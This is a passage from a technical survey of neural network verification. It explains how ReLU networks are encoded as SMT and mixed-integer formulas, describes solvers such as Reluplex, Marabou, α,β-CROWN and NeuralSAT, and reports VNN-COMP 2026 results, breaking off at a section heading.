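4. It computes sin(2) ≈ 0.909 and cos(2) ≈ −0.416, whose product is negative. A run of the real program confirms that x = 2 reaches the branch.

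On three groups of test programs, Gordian covered 28.5% to 115.2% more code than the strongest traditional tool. Gordian checks each input on the original program, so bad helper code can't produce a false bug report, but it can hide a bug. For programs that work on linked data, the language model proposes a few plausible shapes, such as a chain or a ring, and Gordian may never try a shape the model left out.

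*Agentic Concolic Execution* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a larger role. In its system, ConcoLLMic, agents record the conditions along a run and may reason about them in plain language instead of passing them to a solver. The system needs no hand-written models of the environment and works for any programming language. On 12 real programs, the paper reports 115% to 233% more coverage than tools like KLEE. According to ConcoLLMic's project page, each test costs about $0.21 on average. Bouras and Mechtaev found that ConcoLLMic missed the branch in the sine example because it failed to combine that branch's condition with the earlier one on x. SMT solvers handle such combinations well, which is a good reason to keep using them alongside language models.

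In *Symbolon*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) change the program instead. Their system learns on small programs which rewrites make code easier for KLEE to analyze, and an agent then applies these rewrites to large ones. On 32 real programs, the rewrites raised KLEE's line coverage 3.69-fold on average and made each query 123 times as fast. The system also uncovered 21 previously unknown bugs in the latest Linux kernel.

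## How is a neural network written as a formula?

Symbolic execution would treat every ReLU unit as an "if", so a network with 300 units would have up to 2³⁰⁰ paths. Network verifiers usually start from one formula for the whole network instead, which is possible because a ReLU network has no loops. *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026) defines the query with the same three parts as the aircraft example in the introduction: the input conditions, the network's equations and the negated output property.

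### A network with two units

The absolute-value network from the introduction is small enough to write out in full. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and its outputs are y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(−x). Consider two properties:

- Property A: y₁ + y₂ stays below 1.1.
- Property B: y₁ and y₂ are never both at least 0.2.

Both queries begin with the input range and the two units:

```
−1 ≤ x ≤ 1
and ((x ≥ 0 and y₁ = x) or (x ≤ 0 and y₁ = 0))
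and ((x ≤ 0 and y₂ = −x) or (x ≥ 0 and y₂ = 0))
```

The query for A adds y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1.1. It is unsatisfiable because the sum of the outputs is the absolute value of x, which is at most 1. The query for B, which adds y₁ ≥ 0.2 and y₂ ≥ 0.2, is also unsatisfiable because at least one of the two outputs is always 0.

In a larger network, each unit also needs a variable z for its weighted sum. A linear equation defines z in terms of the previous layer's outputs, and an "or" like those above relates the unit's output to z.

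### Collision avoidance and robustness

The collision-avoidance networks come from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft. The system relied on a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and its developers trained 45 networks, less than 3 megabytes in total, as a possible replacement. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). It has five inputs, 300 ReLU units and five outputs, which score the possible advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

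Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties for these networks. The third covers an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The network must not advise "clear of conflict", which means staying on course. The query looks for a case in which it does:

```
1500 ≤ distance ≤ 1800                     (feet)
and −0.06 ≤ angle to intruder ≤ 0.06       (radians, 0 = straight ahead)
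and 3.10 ≤ intruder's heading ≤ 3.141592   (radians, π = opposite to ours)
and 980 ≤ own speed ≤ 1200                 (feet per second)
and 960 ≤ intruder's speed ≤ 1200
and the equations of the network
and clear ≤ weak left
and clear ≤ weak right
and clear ≤ strong left
and clear ≤ strong right
```

Katz and colleagues' solver proved this query unsatisfiable for all 42 networks to which the property applies.

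The real query contains different numbers because the networks work with scaled values. Own speed ranges from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, which the scaling maps to −0.5 to 0.5, so 980 becomes 0.3. *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for the CAISAR platform, which passes queries to several verifiers, converts the score limit of 1,500 from the introduction's example to about 3.99. A mistake in this conversion can lead the solver to return a valid proof of the wrong property.

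Local robustness applies to any classifier. Take an input a with n numbers and label c, and allow each number to change by at most δ:

```
a₁ − δ ≤ x₁ ≤ a₁ + δ
and …
and aₙ − δ ≤ xₙ ≤ aₙ + δ
and the equations of the network
and (some other label's score ≥ the score of c)
```

Here the network's answer is the label with the highest score. The last line is an "or" with one case for each of the other labels, so a query about a handwritten digit has nine cases. Some verifiers don't accept an "or" in the property. According to the tutorial, Marabou was one of them, so CAISAR sent it a separate query for each case and combined the answers.

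Repeating the query with different values of δ shows roughly how robust the network is at that input. For one input to an ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues found a counterexample at δ = 0.05 and proved that none exists at δ = 0.025, so the largest safe δ lies between these values.

### Real numbers, with cases or with 0/1 variables

The most direct encoding uses linear real arithmetic and splits each unit into two cases. SMT-LIB, the common input language of SMT solvers, needs one line per unit, in which "ite" means "if, then, else":

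```
(assert (= y (ite (>= z 0) z 0)))
```

General-purpose solvers can take such formulas as input, but they did badly in a 2017 test. Katz and colleagues gave four of them eight simple satisfiable queries about ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSAT solved two each. Dedicated solvers keep y = ReLU(z) as a single condition and split it into cases only when necessary.

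The mixed-integer encoding replaces the "or" with a variable p that must be 0 or 1. Integer programming solvers, which companies use for planning and scheduling, can then take the query. For the first unit of the small network:

```
y₁ ≥ 0
and y₁ ≥ x
and y₁ ≤ x + M(1 − p)
and y₁ ≤ Mp
```

If p = 1, the second and third lines force y₁ = x. If p = 0, the first and last force y₁ = 0. The constant M must be large enough that the line meant to be inactive excludes no values. M = 1 works here because x is always between −1 and 1.

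With M = 0.5 for both units, the formula would restrict x to the range from −0.5 to 0.5 without warning. The solver would then wrongly report that y₁ + y₂ always stays below 0.9, which is false at x = 1. A very large M is safe in principle but makes the search slow. Integer programming solvers first let p be a fraction, and with M = 1,000, p = 0.5 and x = 0, the formula allows y₁ to be as high as 500. A good encoding therefore needs bounds on every unit's input before the search starts.

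With a valid M, both encodings exactly describe the network as a function on real numbers, but they leave out the rounding in the deployed network.

### Machine words for quantised networks

A quantised network stores its weights and intermediate results as small integers, often with 8 bits, so that it can run on cheap hardware. Formulas about machine words can describe its behaviour exactly, down to each bit.

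Suppose the small network uses signed 4-bit words, which hold the integers from −8 to 7, and a word q stands for the number q/8. The input x = −1 is then the word −8. Its negation, 8, does not fit and wraps around to −8, so both units output 0, whereas y₂ would be 1 over the real numbers. Only a query about machine words can find this fault. Designers often make the hardware clamp such results to 7 instead, and the formula has to encode whichever rule the hardware uses.

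This precision makes the formula large. An ACAS Xu network needs about 13,000 additions for one run. With the adder circuit that SMT solvers use for bit-blasting, a 16-bit addition takes 211 clauses, so a quantised version would need about 2.7 million clauses for the additions. The multiplications add more clauses, although constant weights make them simpler than general multiplications. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) describes an alternative called QVIP, which writes the same integer operations as linear constraints over integers.

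The problem may also be harder in theory. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that it is PSPACE-hard when the property can be a formula about bits, which means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. This result again depends on counting a very wide word as only a few symbols. At a fixed width, such as 8 bits, the problem is in NP.

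### Counting for binarised networks

In a binarised network, every weight is 1 or −1 and every unit outputs a single bit. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) shows how to write such a network exactly as CNF.

One of their examples is a unit with two inputs, each 1 or −1, that fires when x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1.27. The threshold combines several real-valued constants from training. Since x₁ − x₂ is always an integer, rounding the threshold up to −1 does not change when the unit fires. If "true" stands for 1 and "false" for −1, the unit fires when at least one of the literals x₁ and (not x₂) is true. Every unit in such a network reduces to a cardinality constraint, a condition of the form "at least k of these n literals are true".

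The translation to clauses counts the true literals one by one. A new variable r(i, j) means that at least j of the first i literals are true. This is true if r(i − 1, j) is already true, or if r(i − 1, j − 1) and literal i are both true. Four clauses express this. A unit with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 needs about 5,000 such variables and 20,000 clauses. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, note that a few hundred units can produce millions of clauses.

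Narodytska and colleagues ran 200 robustness queries about handwritten digits with the smallest pixel change they tried, and solved 180 with a SAT solver but only 130 with an integer programming version of the same encoding.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, used a SAT solver that stores each cardinality constraint directly instead of translating it into clauses. The solver keeps a running count of the constraint's true and false literals. For example, a unit might fire when at least three of five literals are true. Once three are false, the solver sets the unit's output to false. If the output is already set to true and two literals are false, the solver sets the other three to true. Handling the constraints this way made the solver more than a hundred times as fast.

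They also trained networks to have few connections and low thresholds. For one digit-recognition network, penalising high thresholds cut the average solving time from at least 2,443 seconds to 0.005, while accuracy on unchanged images fell from 98.9% to 96.3%. Verification, including the time to build the formulas, was 338 to 2,441 times as fast as in published results for real-valued networks of the same shape.

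Jia and Rinard describe binarised and real-valued networks as provably right on a comparable share of images "in most cases", which is fair for some of their settings but not all. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with pixel changes of at most 2/255, the smaller binarised network was provably right on 26% of images, against 46% for the real-valued one. Binarising a network makes it easier to verify but produces a different and often less accurate network.

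| Encoding | What it describes exactly | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real arithmetic with cases | the network over the real numbers | up to 2ⁿ combinations for n units |
| Mixed-integer | the same, if M is large enough | the same, plus bounds for every unit |
| Machine words | a quantised network, bit by bit | thousands of clauses per unit |
| Cardinality constraints | a binarised network | accuracy, and many clauses without a special solver |

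### A common format for queries

Before 2020, each verifier had its own format for networks and properties, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). VNN-LIB, a query language based on SMT-LIB, replaced these for properties. The query for property A looks like this in version 2.0, after a line with the version number:

```
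(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= (+ Y[0] Y[1]) 1.1))
```

The operator comes first, so (>= a b) means a ≥ b. The numbers in the declarations give the shape of the input and output. Indices start at 0, so Y[0] is y₁.

An SMT-LIB query contains the whole problem, but a VNN-LIB query leaves out the network's equations. They come from a separate file in ONNX, a common format for trained networks. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that this lets people verify the same file they deploy. The drawback is that ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. *TorchLean* (2026) points out that verifiers interpret these files outside the software that trained the network, so the verifier and the training software can compute different results for the same network.

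Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, and solvers came to accept incompatible dialects. Users also couldn't specify whether a solver should reason about real or floating-point numbers. In version 2.0, every input and output has a type. The type "float32" means the query is about 32-bit floating-point numbers, while "real" explicitly allows the solver to ignore rounding. Declaring "real" records this assumption but doesn't make the answer any more reliable for the deployed network.

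Version 2.0 also allows several networks in one query, which makes it possible to compare two runs. Suppose we want to prove that y₁ never falls when x rises. The query needs the network twice:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [1])
  (declare-output V real [2]))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
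```

The line "equal-to f" means that both declarations use the same file. A similar line, "isomorphic-to", covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Solvers can use this to transfer bounds from one copy to the other. Previously, users had to merge the copies into one ONNX file, which differed from the file they deployed. Other additions let a query refer to values inside a network and to networks with several inputs or outputs.

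*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the following summer, every benchmark in the main track of this annual competition for network verifiers had a version in the new format. Tools fell back on version 1.0 when they encountered a construct they didn't support.

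### Which properties have a formula?

A better language doesn't help with properties that nobody can define, such as the introduction's "recognises cats correctly". A second network could serve as the definition, but the proof would only show that the two networks agree, including on inputs that both get wrong.

Robustness avoids this problem by assuming that the correct label doesn't change close to a known image. The assumption holds only for small δ. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and δ is 0.5, a uniformly grey image lies within δ of every image, so no network can be robust at both an image of a cat and an image of a dog. No formula determines the right δ, and Katz and colleagues expect that people will have to set it separately for different inputs. Even with a good δ, the proof covers only the neighbourhoods of the chosen images, and a new photograph of a cat will almost certainly lie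 outside all of them.

Properties that compare runs of a network are useful because we can state them without knowing the correct output. For example, a higher income should never lower a credit score. A network that gives everyone the same score satisfies this property and is also perfectly robust, so neither property shows that the scores are correct.

ACAS Xu is an easier case, since its inputs are physical quantities and the lookup table provides a reference, but specification was still difficult. Katz and colleagues' second property states that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks. They then learned that the property was wrong, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, which makes this behaviour acceptable. The eighth property also failed, but there the counterexample revealed a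 real discrepancy with the table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. The solver returns a counterexample in both cases, and only someone who knows the application can tell whether the property or the network needs to change.

The CAISAR tutorial also lists a more ambitious goal, that the system should never give advice that may lead to a collision. A condition on the five scores cannot express this goal, because a collision depends on how both aircraft move after the advice. The query would need a model of that movement as well as the network.

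## How do dedicated solvers decide a query about a ReLU network?

If we fix the phase of every ReLU unit, the network becomes linear, and simplex can settle the query quickly. Each active unit outputs its input z, and each inactive unit outputs 0. A unit is unstable if the known bounds on its input allow either phase. A query with n unstable units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases, so 300 unstable units can produce 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many for any solver to check one by one.

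General-purpose SMT solvers do something close to that, because they treat the phases as unrelated Boolean variables and often guess many of them before detecting that some are incompatible. In the 2017 test in which such solvers failed on most of eight simple queries, Katz and colleagues also tried Gurobi, a commercial integer programming solver. It solved three queries in about a second each, apparently because they needed no case splits, and timed out after four hours on the other five. General solvers have improved since, but in *Picid* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues tried cvc5 on ACAS Xu queries and it solved none within two hours.

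Besides putting off splits, dedicated solvers use bounds to discard many combinations at once.

### Reluplex

Reluplex, a solver built by Katz and colleagues, repairs ReLU units the way simplex repairs violated bounds. It stores each unit as a pair of input z and output y, and lets the pair temporarily violate y = max(0, z).

Their worked example uses the same two units as the absolute-value network. Suppose the query asks for an x between −1 and 1 with y₁ + y₂ ≥ 0.5. All values start at 0:

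| Repair | x | z₁ | y₁ | z₂ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₁ + y₂ must be at least 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| y₁ must equal max(0, z₁) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| z₁ must equal x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| z₂ must equal −x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Now everything holds, so x = 0.5 is a solution, and Reluplex never had to choose a phase.

Repairs alone can also repeat forever. The query for property B requires y₁ and y₂ both to be at least 0.2. Repairing the first pair moves x up to 0.2, which breaks the second pair. Repairing the second moves x down to −0.2, which breaks the first again. Reluplex therefore splits on a unit once its pair has been repaired five times, a limit that worked well in tests. The split creates two cases, one with z ≥ 0 and the other with z ≤ 0. Most pairs never reach the limit, so most units need no split.

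Between repairs, Reluplex uses the equations to tighten the bounds on each variable. If the lower bound of a z rises above 0, that unit must be active, and the solver can drop the inactive case. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the units, all the others were fixed as active or inactive. When bounds contradict each other, Reluplex backjumps past the splits that did not contribute to the conflict.

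On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex proved the first property, about a distant, slow intruder, for 41 of 45 networks and timed out on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million case splits in total. Checking the third property, about an intruder straight ahead, took under eight hours in total for the 42 networks tested. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, whereas earlier tools had handled networks with at most 20.

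The size of the input region mattered as much as the size of the network, because a wider region leaves more units unstable. For one input, Reluplex proved robustness in 6 seconds when each input value could change by up to 0.01, but needed 14,560 seconds (about four hours) when each could change by up to 0.1.

### DeepSoI

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, now uses a procedure called DeepSoI by default instead of repairing pairs one by one. DeepSoI adds up the errors of all the units and tries to bring the total down to 0. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* introduced it in 2022, and *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that it became the default because it consistently performs better than the repairs.

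DeepSoI works inside a linear relaxation, in which a unit's output y can be too large for its input z but never smaller than z or 0. The unit's error is y − z if we guess that it is active, and y if we guess that it is inactive. For any fixed set of guesses, the total error is a linear expression, which simplex can minimise. In the query y₁ + y₂ ≥ 0.5 again, if we guess that both units are active, the total is (y₁ − x) + (y₂ + x), which equals y₁ + y₂ and so can't fall below 0.5. DeepSoI then changes a guess, partly at random. If the second unit is now guessed inactive, the total is (y₁ − x) + y₂, which is 0 at x = 0.5, y₁ = 0.5 and y₂ = 0. A total of 0 means that every unit's output is correct for its input, so these values are a real solution.

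If the total stays above 0, Marabou splits on the unit that seems to affect it most. To reduce the work of splitting, the solver adds a variable a = y − z for each unit at the start, with a ≥ 0. The active case is the bound a ≤ 0 and the inactive case is y ≤ 0, so a split changes one bound and adds no equation. Wu and colleagues found that this more than halved the running time of their simplex engine.

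### Bounds and the triangle relaxation

DeepSoI is good at finding solutions, but a proof must show that none exists. The method that needs the least computation is interval propagation, which calculates the range of possible values layer by layer. To find the largest possible value of a weighted sum, it uses the upper bound of every input with a positive weight and the lower bound of every input with a negative weight.

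For the absolute-value network, x lies between −1 and 1, so y₁ and y₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 2. This interval bound is too loose to prove Property A, which requires the sum to stay below 1.1. It doesn't account for both outputs depending on the same x. They can't both be 1, because y₁ is 1 only when x is 1 and y₂ is 1 only when x is −1.

The triangle relaxation keeps this connection. On a graph of y against z, with z between −1 and 1, the ReLU function runs flat from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (1, 1). The smallest convex region that contains this bent line is the triangle with those three corners:

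```
y ≥ 0
y ≥ z
y ≤ (z + 1) / 2
```

For a general range from l to u, with l below 0 and u above it, the last line becomes y ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l). Applying that line to both units proves property A:

```
y₁       ≤ ( x + 1) / 2
y₂       ≤ (−x + 1) / 2
y₁ + y₂  ≤ 1
```

When we add the first two lines, x cancels, and the result contradicts the query's condition y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1.1. The proof covers all phase combinations without splitting.

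A verifier can give all the triangles to a linear programming solver, which finds the best bound they allow but is slow on large networks. Linear bound propagation instead keeps one upper and one lower line for each unit and substitutes them backwards through the layers until only the network's inputs remain. This takes little more than matrix multiplication. Marabou runs such an analysis by default every time its search reaches a new case.

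### Branch and bound

The triangle relaxation doesn't prove property B. The values x = 0, y₁ = 0.2 and y₂ = 0.2 satisfy every inequality in both triangles, although the real network outputs 0 and 0 there. The verifier has to split, and it starts with the first unit:

1. If the first unit is inactive, y₁ is 0. This contradicts y₁ ≥ 0.2.
2. If it is active, x is at least 0 and y₁ = x, so the query requires x ≥ 0.2. The old triangle for the second unit still allows y₂ to be as high as 0.4. But the input of that unit, −x, now lies between −1 and 0, so the unit must be inactive. With the new bounds y₂ is 0, which contradicts y₂ ≥ 0.2.

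Both cases fail, so property B holds. The split alone was not enough to rule out the second case, which is why verifiers recompute bounds after each split. A solver that also works backwards from the output could have skipped the split, because a positive output such as y₁ ≥ 0.2 is possible only in the active phase. Reluplex's bound rules include this step.

Branch and bound repeats the procedure on larger networks. For each case, the verifier computes bounds and discards the case if they rule out a violation. It stops if it finds a real counterexample, and otherwise it splits another unit. The search is complete in principle because a case with all its phases fixed is linear, so a linear programming solver can decide it exactly.

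The order of the splits matters a great deal, as it does in SAT solving. One common rule computes a quick, rough bound for each candidate unit and picks the one that brings the verifier closest to a proof. For networks with few inputs, such as the five of ACAS Xu, verifiers often halve the input ranges instead. This works badly for images, because halving each of 784 pixel ranges once would give 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces. Many verifiers also run a fast adversarial attack first, which adjusts the input step by step to look for a counterexample, and start the search only if the attack finds none.

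### α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition for network verifiers, is built on linear bound propagation. In the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, its developers describe a series of methods that make the bounds tighter. The α and β in the name stand for two sets of numbers that the verifier adjusts during the search.

The α values are slopes. The triangle has two lower edges, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, but bound propagation can carry only one lower line per unit. Any line y ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, and the best choice depends on the property. Take the expression 2y₁ − x in the small network. It equals the absolute value of x, so it never falls below 0. With y₁ ≥ αx, bound propagation gives

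```
2y₁ − x  ≥  (2α − 1)x
```

For x between −1 and 1, both α = 0 and α = 1 give a lower bound of −1. With α = 0.5, x cancels out and the bound is 0, which is exact. α,β-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent, a step-by-step adjustment like the one used to train networks. It can stop at any time, because every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound.

The β values add the split constraints to the bound. Suppose a network has inputs a and b between −1 and 1. The verifier has split on a unit with z = a + b, is working on the active case, and needs a lower bound on 3a + 2b. The input ranges alone give −5. But a + b is at least 0 in this case, so subtracting 2(a + b) cannot increase the expression. This leaves a, which is at least −1, so −1 is a valid lower bound. The multiplier 2 is the β for this split. It works like a multiplier in a Farkas certificate, and gradient ascent can find it along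 with the slopes.

All of this runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast at matrix multiplication and can compute bounds for many cases at once. Simplex is much harder to run in parallel, since each pivot depends on the one before.

α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes, like the cuts that integer solvers use. A triangle describes one unit in isolation, while a cut can connect several. Suppose the search has found that units 1, 2 and 3 can't all be active. In the mixed-integer encoding, where p is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, the cut is p₁ + p₂ + p₃ ≤ 2. This also excludes fractional values such as 0.9 for all three. One of the verifier's methods derives such cuts from cases that the search has already ruled out, so a cut can do much the same work as a learned clause.

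### Clause learning over phases

The first dedicated solvers gave up most of what makes CDCL fast. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, trace this to moving the "or" of each ReLU unit (active or inactive) from the SAT solver to the theory solver. This avoided a combinatorial explosion but left the SAT solver with little to learn from.

Their own verifier, NeuralSAT, brings clause learning back. It gives each unit a Boolean variable that is true when the unit is active, and runs a CDCL search over these variables, with bound propagation and linear programming as the theory solver. Their example is a network with inputs x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −2 and 2:

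```
h₁ = max(0, −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
output = h₂ − h₁ − 1
```

The property is that the output never exceeds 0. Let a₁ and a₂ be the phase variables of the two units.

1. Bound propagation gives an output of at most 1, which decides nothing. NeuralSAT guesses that a₂ is false.
2. Now h₂ is 0, so the output is at most −1. This is a conflict, and NeuralSAT learns the clause (a₂).
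3. Unit propagation makes a₂ true, so x₁ + x₂ is at least 1. Since x₁ is at most 1, x₂ is at least 0, and the input of the first unit is then at least 0.5. That unit must be active, so NeuralSAT sets a₁ to true without guessing.
4. With both phases fixed, the output is 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, which is at most −0.5. This conflict depends on no guess, so the query is unsatisfiable.

In the third step, NeuralSAT checks every undecided unit for a forced phase. Dutertre and de Moura found that such exhaustive searches take too long in a general SMT solver. In NeuralSAT they add only about 4% to the running time on average, because bound propagation already computes the necessary bounds.

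To test the method, Duong and colleagues generated 60 hard robustness queries about 42 networks that classify small colour photographs, leaving out any that two leading verifiers could solve within 20 seconds. With a limit of half an hour per query, NeuralSAT proved 58 of them with restarts and 38 without. Both versions learned clauses, so the experiment measures the benefit of restarting with learned clauses, not of learning itself. α,β-CROWN, which learned no clauses at that time, proved all 60.

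Duong and colleagues point out that a typical clause of 16 literals excludes 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ combinations of phases in their largest network, which has 62,464 units. That is only one combination in 65,536. Clause learning brought no visible advantage on small networks. The 2021 version of Marabou, which had no clause learning, proved 138 ACAS Xu queries and 35 queries on networks for handwritten digits. NeuralSAT, which learns clauses, proved 137 and 34.

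Later versions of NeuralSAT search several cases in parallel and share learned clauses between them. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer report in *NeuralSAT* that the solver proved 1,296 of 2,058 properties from the 2024 competition, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,298. NeuralSAT used the same settings throughout, whereas α,β-CROWN's developers had tuned theirs for each group of problems. α,β-CROWN solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems when tuned, but only 113 with its default settings.

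### Clauses taken from proofs

As in any SMT solver, a learned clause should leave out anything that did not contribute to the conflict. A clause that lists every split so far excludes only the case the search is about to leave, so it prunes nothing in the current search, though it can help after a restart, when the splits come in a different order. Some verifiers look for the relevant splits by solving the case again with fewer conditions, which takes extra time for every conflict.

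Picid connects Marabou, as the theory solver, to the SAT solver CaDiCaL and derives conflict clauses from Marabou's proofs. When Marabou rules out a case, it produces a Farkas certificate, in which only the bounds with nonzero multipliers matter. Some of these bounds follow from earlier bounds, which have certificates of their own. Picid traces them back until only splits and conditions on the input or output remain, then forms the clause from the splits.

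Isac and colleagues compared Picid with the proof-producing version of Marabou, running each on one processor core. The time limit per query was 90 minutes for ACAS Xu and the digits and 30 minutes for the other two groups. Average times cover only queries that all the tested versions solved.

| Queries about | Proved by Marabou | Proved by Picid | Speed-up, unsatisfiable | Speed-up, satisfiable |
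|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (180) | 84 | 98 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Control systems (20) | 8 | 9 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Text classifiers (1,080) | 204 | 249 | 6.1 | 0.8 |
| Handwritten digits (540) | 166 | 212 | 5.8 | 0.56 |

On satisfiable queries about digits, Picid took almost twice as long as Marabou. This makes sense because clauses remove regions without solutions, and a solver whose first guesses are right never needs to visit those regions. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the clauses, since Picid replaced Marabou's whole search engine with CaDiCaL. Running Picid on 16 cores reduced the average time for unsatisfiable ACAS Xu queries only from 256 to 147 seconds. Its parallel workers don't yet share their clauses.

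### Reusing conflicts across queries

Many tasks require a long series of similar queries about one network. For example, to find how far an image can change before its label does, a tool tests one distance after another. Verifiers normally start each query from scratch. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) keep the learned clauses and reuse them for later queries.

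Reusing clauses from an earlier query is sound only when the new query's input region and set of forbidden outputs both lie inside the old query's. In the query for property B, a clause can state that the two units are never both active, because x and −x can't both be at least 0.2. That clause remains valid if we raise 0.2 to 0.3 or shrink the range of x. It fails if we lower 0.2 to 0, since x = 0 then satisfies the query with both units active. A search for the largest safe distance raises and lowers the distance between queries, so each query may reuse clauses only from queries with a larger distance.

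Elsaleh and colleagues added this to Marabou and tried it on three tasks:

- **Safe distance for 1,000 handwritten digits.** The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35. Within the time limit, Marabou finished 185 images instead of 160.
- **Splitting the input region.** The 491 queries came from training a network that certifies a controller for docking spacecraft. Each time Marabou ran out of time on a region, it halved the region and passed on the clauses. The average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92.
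- **Explaining decisions about traffic signs.** The task is to find a small set of pixels that fixes the network's answer whatever the other pixels are. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any clauses to reuse, and for those the average set shrank from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels.

The third task gains little partly because its queries rarely form a chain from looser to stricter. There are also very few clauses by the standards of SAT solving. Marabou recorded about 107 conflicts per digit, and the inherited clauses closed a case or fixed a phase about eight times. A SAT solver can learn millions of clauses in a long run because each conflict takes very little time. A network verifier has to compute bounds for the whole network in each case, so it reaches far fewer conflicts. I suspect this is why better bounds have so far improved these verifiers more than better learning has.

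Conflicts are harder to reuse when the network changes, for instance when engineers round its weights or remove units to make it smaller. A conflict in the old network may not be one in the new one. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) therefore reduces each conflict to a minimal set of phases and checks it again on the compressed network before using it. The paper reports that many conflicts survive the change and that reusing them makes verification considerably faster on compressed ACAS Xu and digit networks.

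## What can neural network verifiers prove in 2026?

At VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers, the best tool answered 94% of the main track's queries correctly in 2026. That rate doesn't apply to neural networks in general, because the people who propose the queries pick networks that verifiers might be able to handle. For one group of queries they replaced most of an object detector with a much smaller network, and for another they cut a transformer to two or three layers.

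### The 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Ten teams chose a machine with a GPU, and the other three chose one with more processor cores instead. The main track had 3,373 queries in 24 groups, with an average time limit of about 140 seconds per query. A group entered the main track if at least half of the participants voted for it. An extended track added 245 queries in six groups.

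A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scored 0. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool in each group got 100. Without this scaling, one group, on classifying sentences, would have dominated the result because it contained almost a third of all queries.

| Tool | Place in 2026 | Score (of 2,400) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Place in 2025 |
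|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | – |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2 |
| NNV | 5 | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 5 |
| CORA | 6 | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 4 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | – |
| nnenum | 11 | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 6 |

α,β-CROWN came first or tied for first in 21 of the 24 groups, and it led all six groups of the extended track. Its own team had proposed seven of the 24, which may have helped.

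*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives the places for 2025. Only seven tools took part to the end that year, on 16 main groups, so the scores are not comparable with those for 2026. Marabou entered in neither year, which leaves NeuralSAT as the main representative of the SMT design. NeuralSAT's drop from second place to fourth is less serious than it looks. Both reports list the same version of its code, so the tool may not have changed. In 2026 it found more proofs than PyRAT, but the organisers counted 94 of its answers as wrong, which reduced its score to zero in two groups. If it had answered "unknown" in those 94 cases, it would have scored about 1,866 and come third.

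SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal entry that runs an adversarial attack, then bound propagation, and never splits a query into cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The extra work in a modern verifier therefore helps mostly with finding proofs.

### Vibecheck

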